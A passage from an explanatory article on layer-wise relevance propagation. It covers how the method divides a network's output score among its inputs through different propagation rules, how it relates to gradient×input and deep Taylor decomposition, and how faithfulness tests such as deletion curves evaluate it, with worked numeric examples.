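# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how it assigns credit inside a neural network, and how far its faithfulness tests support trust in it for language models

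## What an attribution claims, and what would make it trustworthy

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It starts from the score the network gave one answer, such as "dog" for a photograph, and passes that score backward, layer by layer, until every input and internal unit has a share of it, called its relevance. LRP was introduced in 2015 for image classifiers and has since been adapted to the transformer, the architecture of large language models. Researchers disagree about whether these shares deserve trust, partly because they mean different things by trust.

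### What a neural network computes

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and these numbers are the network's activations. A single unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant called the bias. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1, the sum is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The simplest common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the 5 stays a 5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) likens such functions to thresholds, which pass a signal on only when the combined inputs are strong enough. Without nonlinear functions, the layers would reduce to one big weighted sum, which would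 be easy to explain.

Training sets the network's weights and biases, often billions of them, by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. The network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. LRP usually explains a logit, or the difference between two logits, rather than a probability.

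LRP was designed for convolutional networks, which take the pixels of an image as input. Their layers slide small grids of weights across the image, so each grid responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine those responses over increasingly large regions, and the last layers turn the result into a logit for each class of object.

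A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a logit for every token that could come next. It first converts each token into a list of numbers, the embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running total, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention layers move information between positions. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then blends information from those positions in those proportions. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, this lets a nearby "water" or "mud" push "bank" toward the riverbank sense. MLP blocks work on one position at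 a time, using weighted sums and a nonlinear function much like the neuron above. Before each layer, a normalisation step rescales the numbers to a standard size. A last set of weights converts the final position's running total into logits.

Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit is nearly a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding. Each term measures how much that component added directly to the logit. The terms don't show which words mattered, because a head in a late layer works on numbers that earlier layers have already blended from many tokens through multiplications and thresholds, and the hard part is tracing a score back through that blending.

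### The attribution problem

An attribution gives each input or internal unit of a network a score for how much it contributed to one output. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a logit of 12 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. If the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, a typical size, the attribution scores each of its 50,176 pixels by how much of the 12 it accounts for. People usually view the scores as a heat-map laid over the picture. If the heat-map highlights the lawn but not the dog, they will suspect that the classifier learned to detect grass.

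For language, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use subject-verb agreement as an example in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is", and the attribution divides the gap between those two logits among the five words. Anyone who knows English grammar would expect "keys" to get most of it. If "cabinet" does instead, either the model reached the right verb in a strange way or the attribution method misrepresented what the model did, and the heat-map looks the same in both cases.

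### Faithful and convincing are different things

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores reflect what the network used, whether or not they look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and accepts the explanation without question.

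*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a milder example in its discussion of explanations that language models write about themselves. A model might say that it judged the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" to be negative because of the word "boring". Readers would find that explanation convincing even if the verdict had really come from "but".

Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not get around this, because an explanation can help without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

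Researchers also cannot check attributions against a list of correct ones, because no such list exists for a trained network. A person who could say which inputs the model used would already understand the model and would not need the attribution. People can label which inputs *should* matter, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using such labels, since an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Arras and colleagues do use them, taking the verb's grammatical subject as the right answer, and score only sentences where the model picked the correct verb form. That helps, but a model can still choose "are" because of some other plural word in the sentence, and a faithful attribution would then score worse for crediting that word.

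Artificial set-ups are the exception. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods in controlled environments where a mask records which features count. The tests measure precision (the share of the total attribution that falls on features in the mask) and recall (the share of the mask that the attribution covers). Failure in these tests is a reason to doubt a method, but passing them doesn't show that it works on a language model with billions of trained weights.

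Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation simplifies and so loses information, which means that anyone who looks for an input on which it fails will find one. They therefore consider proof by counterexample unproductive and propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. By that standard, a toy case in which LRP gives an odd answer is some evidence against it, but how often real networks resemble the toy case matters more.

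### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

One meaning is that the scores add up to the output. LRP's designers made this a requirement called conservation, under which relevance sums to the same total in every layer. In the neuron above, the two inputs contribute 6 and −2, and the bias supplies the remaining 1 of the 5. Arras and colleagues note that in whole networks, too, the token scores sum exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. Conservation is easy to verify and lets readers treat the scores as shares of the output, but it is weak evidence because assigning the whole 5 to either input would also satisfy it.

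Trustworthy can also mean that the scores predict how the output responds to a change. The simplest such score is the leave-one-out score, which is how much the output drops when one input is removed and the rest are kept. Setting the neuron's first input to zero makes its sum −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output drops by 5, not 6. Setting the second to zero instead raises the output from 5 to 7, for a score of −2. The two leave-one-out scores total 3, although the output was 5. A single threshold is therefore enough to make the two meanings of trustworthy differ. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that they coincide in a purely linear network, where LRP gives exactly the leave-one-out scores.

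Multiplication drives them further apart, and attention layers multiply activations by one another all the time. You and colleagues take a network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A common LRP rule for products splits relevance equally between the two factors, so the result depends on which pair the network multiplies first:

| Input | Relevance if computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | Relevance if computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | Leave-one-out score |
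|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The relevances in each column sum exactly to the output, 24. Neither column predicts the effect of removing a factor, since removing any one of them reduces the output to zero. You et al. count the difference between the columns as a defect because it violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

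Whether this is a defect depends on a third meaning, that the scores describe the network's mechanism. Elhage and colleagues describe this aim as working back from a trained transformer to the computation inside it, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. For someone with that aim, the two networks differ, and a description that could not tell them apart would be incomplete. This only partly defends LRP, because the equal split is a convention of the method, and nothing in the arithmetic makes the 4 worth twice as much as the 3.

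The second meaning also covers several different requirements. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) sort eight published measures by what they require of an explanation. Some test whether the scores match the size of the changes in output. Infidelity, for instance, averages the squared gap between the predicted and observed changes. Others test whether disturbing the highlighted inputs lowers the model's score, or whether those inputs alone are enough to keep it up. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two popular removal measures can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

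A made-up film-review classifier shows how that can happen. It gives a review 8 points for negativity if it contains "dreadful" or "awful", with no extra points for both, and 1 more if it contains "slow". A review with all three words scores 9. Deleting "dreadful" changes nothing, because "awful" is still there, while deleting "slow" lowers the score by 1. By the deletion measure, "slow" is the better explanation. But keeping only "dreadful" retains 8 of the 9 points, while keeping only "slow" retains 1. Language is full of this sort of redundancy, so the conflict is probably not rare. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to the explanations themselves, which are lists of scores with no stated meaning. The scores could be meant to predict changes, rank the inputs, or pick out a few important ones, and each reading needs a different test.

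A language model has no natural setting for an absent word, so experimenters who "remove" one put in zeros, a random token or a mask instead. For this reason, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness with two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires training to have covered inputs altered in that way, since otherwise the measured effect may only show how the model behaves on input unlike its training data. They argue that explaining an ordinary model after training guarantees neither condition. They have a stake in this argument because they trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy both, but the point about validity applies to any removal test on any model.

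### Four positions on LRP

Much of the dispute over LRP is about which of these meanings a given test measures, and the main positions weigh them differently.

Defenders hold that LRP is trustworthy because it repeatedly outperforms other methods in tests that remove the highest-ranked inputs. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), for example, LRP beat the other methods in a test that masked genes in order of relevance. The test covered three models of cell biology, two of them built on the language models Gemma2 and Pythia. But the study also used this kind of test to choose LRP's propagation rules (the formulas that pass a layer's relevance to its inputs) for each model, which gives LRP some advantage in the comparison.

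Critics, including You and colleagues, argue that the rules can produce scores with no firm connection to the function the network computes, regardless of what the scores add up to.

Critics of the tests argue that the usual experiments cannot settle the dispute between the two camps, because removing parts of an input produces unnatural inputs and different removal-based measures give conflicting results.

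A more modest position is that relevance is only a quick way to predict the effects of interventions, not an explanation. These interventions include activation patching, which replaces an activation inside the model with its value from another prompt. Exact leave-one-out scores for a prompt of 1,000 tokens take 1,000 extra runs of the model, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues suggest that methods like LRP might predict these effects better than the gradient-based estimates already in use, which rely on the slope of the output at each activation.

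## How LRP passes a score backward through the layers

LRP first runs the network forward as usual and stores every activation. It then starts the backward pass from the logit of the answer the user wants to explain, which need not be the one the network scored highest.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a set of constraints rather than a single formula. A unit's relevance must equal the sum of the portions it receives from the layer above, and the portions it sends to the layer below must add up to the same amount. If both constraints hold throughout the network, total relevance is conserved from layer to layer. Any procedure that meets them counts as LRP, and Bach and colleagues note that such procedures can give different results.

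### The basic rule, and what biases absorb

The simplest way to divide a neuron's relevance is in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. Write xᵢ for an input and wᵢⱼ for the weight that connects it to neuron j. The input's contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron's sum zⱼ is the total of these contributions plus the bias bⱼ. The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0 or the z-rule, is then:

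Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The fraction is the input's share of neuron j's sum, and Σⱼ adds up what the input receives from all the neurons it feeds. A contribution with the opposite sign to the sum has a negative share, so the other shares total more than 100%.

ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. A neuron whose ReLU output is zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance under the basic rule. Convolutions are weighted sums and follow the same formula as other layers. Image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small group. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* how that activation receives all the relevance.

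A bias is part of a neuron's sum but doesn't come from any input, so the total relevance passed to the inputs can differ from the neuron's own. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs together receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). In the previous section's neuron, whose inputs contributed 6 and −2, the bias absorbed 1 of the 5 units of relevance. A bias can also add relevance. If the bias were −1, the neuron's output and relevance would both be 3, but its inputs would still receive 6 and −2, for a total of 4.

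*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to handle the bias. One can treat it as an extra neuron whose activation is always one, so its share still counts toward the total. One can also spread its share equally over the real inputs, or leave the bias out of the formula. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check the software, since any remaining gap between the sum of the token scores and the logit then points to a programming error.

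The division by zⱼ causes a different problem when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1. Its sum is 0.1, so the basic rule sends down 50 and −49. These still total 1, but they would swamp the relevance of everything else in the layer. The ε-rule, also from the 2015 paper, adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

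Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the neuron passes down 25 and −24.5, which total only 0.5 because ε absorbs the other half of its relevance. A neuron with a sum of 10 would lose only about 1%. The rule therefore reduces the relevance passed down by neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel each other out, but it no longer fully conserves relevance.

### One network, three answers

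A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how much depends on the rule. It has no biases, and its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- y = h₁ − h₂ = 2

Under the basic rule, the output's relevance of 2 splits into 3 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, which are their contributions to y. The contributions to h₁ were 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. The contributions to h₂ were 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Its relevance of −1 reverses both signs, so x₁ gets −2 and x₂ gets 1. Adding these up, x₁ receives 1 − 2 = −1 and x₂ receives 2 + 1 = 3. The relevance of x₁ is negative because it contributes more to h₂, which lowers the output, than to h₁, which raises it.

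Other rules give more weight to positive contributions. The γ-rule, a 2019 addition, does this by enlarging every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before it computes the shares. With w⁺ for the positive part of a weight (the weight itself if positive, otherwise zero), the formula is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γw⁺ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γw⁺ₖⱼ)] · Rⱼ

With γ = 1, positive weights double. The contributions to the output become 6 and −1, so h₁ gets 6/5 of the relevance, or 2.4, and h₂ gets −1/5, or −0.4. Both weights into h₁ are positive, so x₁ still gets one third of its relevance, or 0.8, and x₂ gets two thirds, or 1.6. The contributions to h₂ become 4 and −1, so x₁ gets 4/3 of its relevance, or −0.53, and x₂ gets −1/3, or 0.13. The totals are about 0.27 for x₁ and 1.73 for x₂.

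Bach and colleagues had already proposed the αβ-rule, which divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ − β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ⱼ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, and z⁻ⱼ is the sum of the negative ones. (The 2015 paper equivalently writes the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1.) With the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, the rule conserves relevance only at neurons with contributions of both signs. In the example, h₁ has no negative contributions, so it would pass down twice the relevance it received.

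Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes that difficulty by ignoring negative contributions. This case is called the z⁺-rule. In networks whose activations are never negative, the γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows without limit. In the example, h₂ lowers the output, so it receives no relevance. All the relevance goes to h₁, which passes a third of it to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

| | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Total for x₁ and x₂ |
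|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| z⁺-rule | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out score | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All three rules conserve the output of 2, but they differ on whether x₁ counted for or against it. Setting x₁ to zero doesn't settle the matter, because h₁ drops to 2 and h₂ drops to 0, which leaves y at 2. Even within the γ rule, the relevance of x₁ is negative when γ is below 0.5, zero at 0.5, and positive above that.

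Conservation alone therefore cannot determine how relevance should be distributed. The 2015 paper that introduced LRP warns that a conserving decomposition need not be unique or meaningful, and gives an example that shares relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. Every input then gets relevance with the same sign as the output, even inputs that pushed the output the other way. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) adds the cruder example of spreading the score evenly over all pixels, which also conserves relevance perfectly.

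The rules can also differ on other requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that some LRP rules give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. This happens in the example if we change h₂ to ReLU(x₁) and keep the same inputs. The hidden neurons are still 3 and 1 and the output is still 2, but for any inputs that aren't negative, y = (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ = x₂, so x₁ no longer affects the output. The basic rule gives x₁ a relevance of 0, because the 1 it receives through h₁ cancels the −1 it receives through h₂. The z⁺-rule still gives it 0.67, a third of the output, because it sends no negative relevance through h₂ to cancel what x₁ receives through h₁.

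### Why the basic rule equals gradient×input

The basic rule gets that case right because its relevance scores equal those of gradient×input in every ReLU network without biases. Gradient×input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input.

The proof works backward from the output. The output's relevance is y, and the slope of y with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds in some layer, so that each neuron's relevance is Rⱼ = hⱼgⱼ, where hⱼ is its activation and gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If the neuron is active, ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so hⱼ = zⱼ. The basic rule then gives input i a share of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ, which simplifies to xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. Inactive neurons add nothing to either the relevance or the slope. Input i therefore receives, from the whole layer, xᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ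 over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is the slope of the output with respect to xᵢ, so the claim also holds one layer down. Repeating this step extends it to the network's input.

In the example, h₁ rises at a rate of 1 and h₂ at a rate of 2 as x₁ increases, so the slope of y = h₁ − h₂ with respect to x₁ is −1. For x₂, the rates are 1 and −0.5, so the slope is 1.5. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives −1 and 3, the same values as the basic rule.

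LRP's designers, Bach and colleagues, had presented it as different from methods based on derivatives, and noted that it works even with activation functions that have no derivative. But a year later, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient×input when the activation functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proved the same layer by layer for networks with ReLU and max-pooling. Both results hold for networks with biases if the calculation counts the biases as additional inputs.

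The 2016 paper that proved this equivalence presents it as a point in LRP's favour. Once an input has fixed which neurons are on, a ReLU network is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The basic rule gives the terms of that sum, so its scores are a valid breakdown of the function the network computes at that input. But the equivalence also means that the basic rule offers nothing in such networks that an ordinary gradient would not, and has all the gradient's weaknesses.

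With other activation functions the two methods differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved that the ε-rule, with ε small enough to ignore, works like the chain rule but replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. For an active ReLU neuron, the slope and the ratio are both 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, they can differ widely. At an input of 2, tanh outputs about 0.96, so the ratio is 0.48, but the slope is only 0.07. LRP therefore passes almost seven times as much through the neuron as the gradient does. This is arguably better for explaining what produced the output, since the neuron contributed its 0.96 whether or not a small change in its input would have altered that value.

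A modest ε changes little in ReLU networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied the ε-rule with ε = 0.1 at every layer of networks trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. The scores resembled those from gradient×input but were distributed somewhat more smoothly.

### Why practitioners change rules with depth

Even the two-neuron example shows the main weakness of gradients. As x₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the output rises to 2.5. At that point h₂ switches off, and the output falls back to 2 as x₁ continues to 0. The slope is −1 when x₁ is above 0.5 and +1 when it is below, so the basic rule's −1 is correct for small changes to x₁ but doesn't describe how the output changes once x₁ drops below 0.5.

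A deep network has thousands or millions of such switches, so slopes can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. This effect is called gradient shattering, and it makes a heat-map built from those slopes look like noise. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues write in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that the basic rule works well in small networks, such as the early digit reader LeNet-5, but produces overly intricate heat-maps in deeper ones.

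Using the αβ-rule in every layer avoids the noise but can produce nearly the same heat-map for different classes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers, a photograph of a cat and a dog, and produced one heat-map for "tiger cat" and another for "Bernese mountain dog". With the αβ-rule (α = 1) in every layer, both heat-maps were smooth and highlighted almost the same areas. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) later explained mathematically why repeated use of the z⁺-rule has this effect.

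Practitioners therefore combine rules. The usual recipe has three parts:

- **Near the output**, in the fully connected layers, they use the basic rule or the ε-rule with a small ε. These layers combine features into evidence for and against each class, so negative contributions are needed to tell the classes apart.
- **In the convolutional layers** they use the αβ-rule or the γ-rule. Samek and colleagues argue that the separate positive or negative effect of each pixel is hard to identify here, and that it is more practical to give relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions.
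- **At the input** they use a rule made for pixels, or the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs whatever their weights and values.

Example code from TU Berlin uses the basic rule in the top layer, the ε-rule in the layer below (with ε set to a tenth of the typical size of that layer's sums), and the γ-rule with γ = 0.1 below that.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether combining rules helps by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside boxes that people had drawn around objects in photographs. They used 50,000 images from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. Combined rules were better at placing relevance on the object and distinguishing between classes than earlier uses of a single rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes combinations as more faithful in practice than any single rule.

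The box measure assumes that the classifiers recognised objects from the objects themselves, not their surroundings. The researchers tested this by painting over either the object or the background with the average colour. Hiding the object lowered the logit more, especially when the object was small. That supports the assumption on average, but if the network relied on the background in a particular image, the measure would give a faithful heat-map a low score. Some of the recipe also improves readability more than accuracy. The flat rule does not depend on what the network computed, and applying it to more layers only makes the heat-map coarser. Earlier studies had used it partly to make heat-maps easier to read.

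Language models seem to need less noise reduction. Achtibat and colleagues found pronounced noise in transformers that process images and reduced it by using the γ-rule in the linear layers. They saw no such noise in language models, where they kept the ε-rule for linear layers. Arras and colleagues also report that the ε-rule works well on text. Attention and normalisation still require their own rules.

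### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had also designed LRP, acknowledged in 2015 that people had chosen rules mostly by heuristics and typically set α and ε to whatever gave heat-maps of the desired quality. The best settings also varied between networks. With α = 2 and β = 1, the heat-maps were good for one image classifier, CaffeNet, but tended to be too sparse for another, GoogleNet. Montavon and colleagues developed deep Taylor decomposition to try to derive rules from a principle.

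The principle comes from calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at one point from its value and slopes at another. Suppose the function is a classifier's score f, and choose a reference input x̃ at which the score is zero, called a root point. The expansion then has no constant term:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (slope of f at x̃ with respect to input i) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term belongs to one input and can serve as that input's relevance. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The two pictures then differ only in the building, so the surrounding trees and sky receive no relevance.

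Applying this to a whole network at once works badly. Searching for a root point takes many runs of the network and may fail. Bach and colleagues had also noted that a root close to the original image can look identical to it, because tiny pixel changes can be enough to alter a network's decision. The difference between the two images then explains very little.

Deep Taylor decomposition instead performs a separate, much easier expansion for each neuron. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs with the same form as the neuron itself, Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ). As long as the neuron is active this function is linear, so the expansion has no error. Finding a root means moving the inputs in some direction until the neuron's sum reaches zero. If vᵢ is how far input i moves relative to the others, the algebra gives a general rule:

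Rᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Each way of choosing the direction gives a different propagation rule. Neuron h₂ from the example has inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 2 and −0.5, and a value of 1. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 between the two inputs.

| Direction of search from (1, 2) | Root point | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs toward zero at the same rate | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 | Basic rule |
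| Shrink both, but x₁, which has a positive weight, at twice the rate | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33 and −0.33 | γ-rule, γ = 1 |
| Shrink only x₁ | (0.5, 2) | 1 and 0 | z⁺-rule |
| Go straight to the nearest root | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 and 0.06 | w²-rule |

For example, the z⁺-rule lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.5, where the weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Only x₁ has changed, and its weight is 2, so it receives all the relevance, 0.5 × 2 = 1. The w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and suits inputs that can take any value.

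Montavon and colleagues derive the zᴮ-rule for pixels, whose values have a fixed range. The rule keeps the root point between the lowest permitted value l and the highest permitted value h. It replaces each contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ in the basic rule with xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ − hᵢw⁻ᵢⱼ, where w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. In images that code black as zero, the basic rule always assigns black pixels zero relevance, even if a neuron responds to darkness at that spot. The extra terms in the zᴮ-rule mean that these pixels can receive relevance.

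In this framework, choosing a formula means choosing a reference point, or root point, and people can argue about which reference point is better. A root point should be an input that could actually occur, and it should be close to the real one. The basic rule does poorly by this standard because its root point is zero, which is usually far from the data. Samek and colleagues suggest this as another reason the rule's explanations are noisy, since a distant reference point can introduce irrelevant differences. The ε-rule corresponds to a reference point somewhat closer to the real input.

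The derivation also requires every bias to be zero or negative, so that the neuron is certain to have a root. Real networks have positive biases too, and Montavon and colleagues treat these as extra neurons that can receive relevance. They also want relevance never to be negative, which they say amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The example network breaks that assumption, since h₂ counts against the output.

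The largest step is extending the method from one layer to many, because a hidden neuron's relevance in a deep network also depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as the neuron's activation multiplied by further terms, argue that those terms depend only weakly on the inputs below, and treat them as constant. Critics later challenged this approximation. It lets the method work without extra training, but requires every layer except the first to use the z⁺-rule.

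Montavon and colleagues trained small networks to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Deep Taylor heat-maps put most of the relevance on the target digit, and the scores summed to the output or close to it. An ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of the total. On photographs, though, LRP with hand-picked settings produced sharper heat-maps than the derived rules did, and it tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the picture. Montavon and colleagues had no explanation for this and left the question to future work.

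## The case for trust: LRP finds the evidence that image classifiers use

LRP's designers had chosen many of its settings by looking at heat-maps, so they needed evidence that did not depend on how a heat-map looks. Between 2015 and 2020, Montavon, Samek, Müller, Lapuschkin (who had earlier published under the name Bach) and their colleagues gathered that evidence from experiments on image classifiers. They also argued that relevance is the right thing to measure.

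### Explaining a score, not a change in the score

The gradient of the "car" score at a pixel measures how the score would respond to a slight change in that pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, argue that this shows what would make the picture more or less like a car to the network, but doesn't explain why the network classified it as one. The journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned* (2017), illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter, in which the street has a notable gradient although it is hardly evidence of a scooter.

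LRP divides up the score itself, so its values have a sign and a common scale. When Samek and colleagues asked why a network might read a handwritten 3 as a 9, LRP gave negative relevance to the gap at the upper left, where a 9 has a stroke that closes its loop. It gave positive relevance to the gap at the lower left, because a 9 has no stroke there either. The common scale lets researchers add up relevance over a region or average it over many images. With gradients, a few images with very large values could dominate the average.

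Samek and colleagues also argue that LRP avoids the sudden jumps that make gradients noisy. Their argument supports LRP's modified rules but not the basic rule, which jumps wherever the gradient does. In the previous section's two-neuron network, h₂ switches off as x₁ falls past 0.5. The basic rule's relevance for x₁ then jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, while the z⁺-rule gives 0.5 on both sides. The ε-rule also removes the jump, because it makes a neuron whose sum is almost zero pass down almost no relevance.

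### The deletion test

If relevance identifies what a network used, destroying the most relevant parts of an image should lower the score quickly. Bach and colleagues first tested this in 2015 on images with only two pixel values, by flipping pixels from one value to the other. Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by relevance.
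2. Replace the highest-ranked region with uninformative values, run the network again, and record its score for the original class.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue down the ranking. The recorded scores form the most-relevant-first curve.
4. Restore the image and repeat the process from the bottom of the ranking up. This gives the least-relevant-first curve.

A good ranking makes the first curve drop steeply and keeps the second one high until near the end. Two measures summarise the curves. Write f₀ for the original score, and Mₖ and Lₖ for the scores after k replacements in the two orders, up to a total of n replacements:

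Area over the curve = [Σₖ (f₀ − Mₖ)] / (n + 1)

Area between the curves = [Σₖ (Lₖ − Mₖ)] / (n + 1)

Both sums start at k = 0, and researchers average the results over many images. The area over the curve is the average drop in the score when they remove the most relevant regions first. The area between the curves is the average gap between the scores for the two removal orders.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier gives a score of 10 to an image with four regions. Method 1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and method 2 ranks them C, A, D, B.

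| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Method 1, least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Method 2, most relevant first | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Method 2, least relevant first | 10 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

For method 1, the drops in the first row are 0, 6, 8, 10 and 10, so the area over the curve is 34/5 = 6.8. The gaps between its two curves are 0, 6, 7, 6 and 0, so the area between them is 19/5 = 3.8. For method 2, the same two areas are 5.0 and 0.2. The second is close to zero because the method's curves cross, since replacing its lowest-ranked region, B, causes a larger drop than replacing its highest-ranked region, C.

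The test depends only on how a method ranks the regions. Method 1 would get the same result whether it gave region A a relevance of 5 or 500, as long as A still ranked first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* therefore classifies the area over the curve as a test of whether an explanation's ordering agrees with the model's behaviour. Samek and colleagues count this in LRP's favour, since a method doesn't score higher for conserving relevance and the test therefore has no built-in bias toward LRP. But a good result also doesn't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

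### LRP against gradients and deconvolution

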